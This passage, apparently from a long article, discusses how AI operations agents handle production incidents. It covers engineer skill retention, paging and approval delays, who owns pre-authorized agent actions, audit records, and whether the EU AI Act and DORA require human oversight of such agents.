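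Agents can also make inexperienced engineers more effective. One of Palcuie's newer teammates, two or three months into the job and not yet trained for on-call duty, used Claude to find the cause of a crash in the logs before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of them. But engineers still need experience to recognize a plausible wrong diagnosis. Palcuie had corrected Claude six or seven times for treating a lost cache as a shortage of capacity, and he expects that a new engineer would have believed Claude.

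Google and Palcuie are partly talking about different skills. Engineers lose little if they forget the commands for draining a cell. Judging a diagnosis is more important, and Google's plan depends on it, because experts must verify the Golden data and take over the incidents that agents escalate. If engineers no longer work on incidents, it isn't clear how the next experts will learn to do either. The agent may also be unavailable. Palcuie's job includes fixing Claude when Claude is down, and a company whose agent runs on an outside model could lose the agent and some of its own services in the same outage.

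Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on simulators, although nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. An operations team could reserve some routine daytime incidents for its engineers. In the earlier rollback example, asking was already the better policy when an engineer could answer within five minutes, so this practice would have little downside if she also works quickly. She could write down her own diagnosis before opening the agent's. LeadDev recommends this kind of recall over rereading for retaining knowledge, and it would also reduce the agent's influence on her thinking.

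Kiro's team puts more effort into what the agent learns. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook or changes one in its library of 107, and engineers review the draft. According to Somarouthu, the next investigation of an identical alarm then starts where the last one left off. The reviewers presumably learn something from the drafts, but they are checking a finished account of an incident that the agent investigated.

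### Taking over from an agent

People also take over more slowly when they haven't been following events. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide after it failed, and people kept better track when they had more control over the task. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an engineer woken after a mitigation fails has no time to do that.

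Like the approval delay, this delay depends heavily on when the agent or the monitoring software wakes the engineer. Suppose the shop's agent has standing permission and starts its rollback at 03:04, but the release wasn't the cause. The rollback finishes at 03:09, and the agent watches the error rate for ten minutes before paging her at 03:19. If she again needs 11 minutes to reach her laptop, she starts work at 03:30. If the monitoring software had paged her at 03:00, she would have started at 03:11.

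The agent could instead page her at 03:09 if payments show no sign of recovery. She would then start at 03:20, but the agent would sometimes page her unnecessarily when a service was recovering slowly. For a total outage, the company should probably page her at once and let the agent act while she gets up. She can read about a small fault in the morning.

An agent that needs approval should leave the page unacknowledged until a person answers it. In Microsoft's 3:47 a.m. example, the agent acknowledges the page in PagerDuty, a paging service, then posts its proposal and waits for approval. Acknowledging a page normally stops the service from calling people, so unless the company has set up another alert for proposals, the agent could be waiting for an engineer who is still asleep.

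Approval rights can cause a similar delay. Only users with the administrator role can approve actions by Microsoft's agent, so an ordinary user on call can read a proposed action but can't approve it.

An engineer who is awake can guide an agent as well as approve or stop it. Google's interface shows her AI Operator's reasoning as it works and lets her comment on each step or direct the agent to look elsewhere. This keeps her informed before she has to take over, which should reduce the delay that Endsley and Kiris observed.

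### Who is responsible for an unapproved action

The on-call engineer is responsible for restoring the service, but she can't reasonably answer for a decision she never saw. Somebody else decided that the agent could make this kind of change without approval. Each class of action should therefore have a named owner who sets its conditions, reviews its results and can withdraw the permission. If the owner leaves the company, the permission should lapse until somebody else takes over as owner.

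Large companies already allow some changes without individual approval. In IT service management, a standard change is a low-risk, well-understood change that follows a documented procedure and is authorized in advance. Other changes go through individual review, with a faster route for emergencies.

A restart of a small service fits this category fairly well. But with a conventional standard change, a person still decides when it is appropriate. An operations agent makes that decision itself, so the advance authorization has to cover the circumstances as well as the command. For the shop's rollback it might look like this:

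| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action class | Roll back the checkout program by one release |
| Owner | A named engineer on the payments team |
| Conditions | Errors began within 30 minutes of the release; no database change since the older version |
| Limit | One rollback per incident |
| Notification | Message at the start; page after five minutes without improvement |
| Undo | Release the newer version again, after repeating the database check |
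| Expiry | After 90 days, or when the model changes |

Microsoft says that in Autonomous mode "pre-approved sub-agents" carry out actions automatically. A sub-agent is a specialized assistant that the main agent can call on. Approving a sub-agent permits more than approving a standard change, because the sub-agent may have several actions to choose from. Microsoft also lets the agent create a work item instead of acting. This suits companies whose rules require individual review, but the change then has to wait for that review.

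Borrowed credentials can blur responsibility. If Microsoft's agent lacks permission for a command, it asks to use an administrator's permissions, even in Autonomous mode. The result shows who granted the permission, so it is clear who authorized the command, but with one click a tired engineer can let the agent do something its own role forbids. Google is stricter and permanently records every agent action under the agent's own identity.

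For each mitigation, Microsoft logs the agent's identity, the operation, the time, the diagnosis or condition that prompted it, and the result. An engineer taking over would also want a list of actions still in progress and the previous value of whatever the agent changed, so that she can restore it. Kiro's agent links each claim to the query that produced it, so an engineer can check a doubtful step without repeating the whole investigation.

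The record also has to be short enough to use during an incident. Palcuie recommends having Claude summarize the incident channel at the end of a shift, with links to the original discussions. He is more cautious about the post-incident reviews it drafts, because a convincing but unchecked account can spread errors through the company. His team has Claude mark anything it is unsure of for a person to resolve. These marks would also help in night handovers.

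### Whether EU law requires human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. One high-risk category could include operations agents, and the duties for it apply from 2 December 2027. This category covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical infrastructure, including critical digital infrastructure. The digital part means services such as cloud computing, data centres, DNS and content delivery networks, by reference to another EU law. An agent that restarts an online shop's checkout program is therefore outside the category, unless the shop also runs such infrastructure.

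An agent at a cloud provider would fall within it only if it counts as a safety component. The Act's explanatory text describes these as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health, safety and property, and gives fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. On that reading, an agent that controls a data centre's cooling might qualify, but one that rolls back software probably would not.

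However, the definition in the Act as adopted in 2024 also includes a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A bad traffic drain at a cloud provider could interrupt a hospital's systems, so a regulator might argue that an agent with permission to drain traffic meets this definition. The narrower reading seems more likely for ordinary restarts and rollbacks, but nobody has tested that reading in court because the duties haven't started yet.

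Even for a high-risk system, the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy. An L3 agent could probably comply if a trained person can follow what it does and stop it, but an engineer who is asleep when the agent acts probably doesn't provide effective oversight. The company would also find it hard to defend letting its engineers' skills decline.

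The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks and other financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems. A standard change with an owner and written conditions might satisfy the approval requirement, but a general permission for an agent to fix production as it sees fit would be much harder to reconcile with the act.
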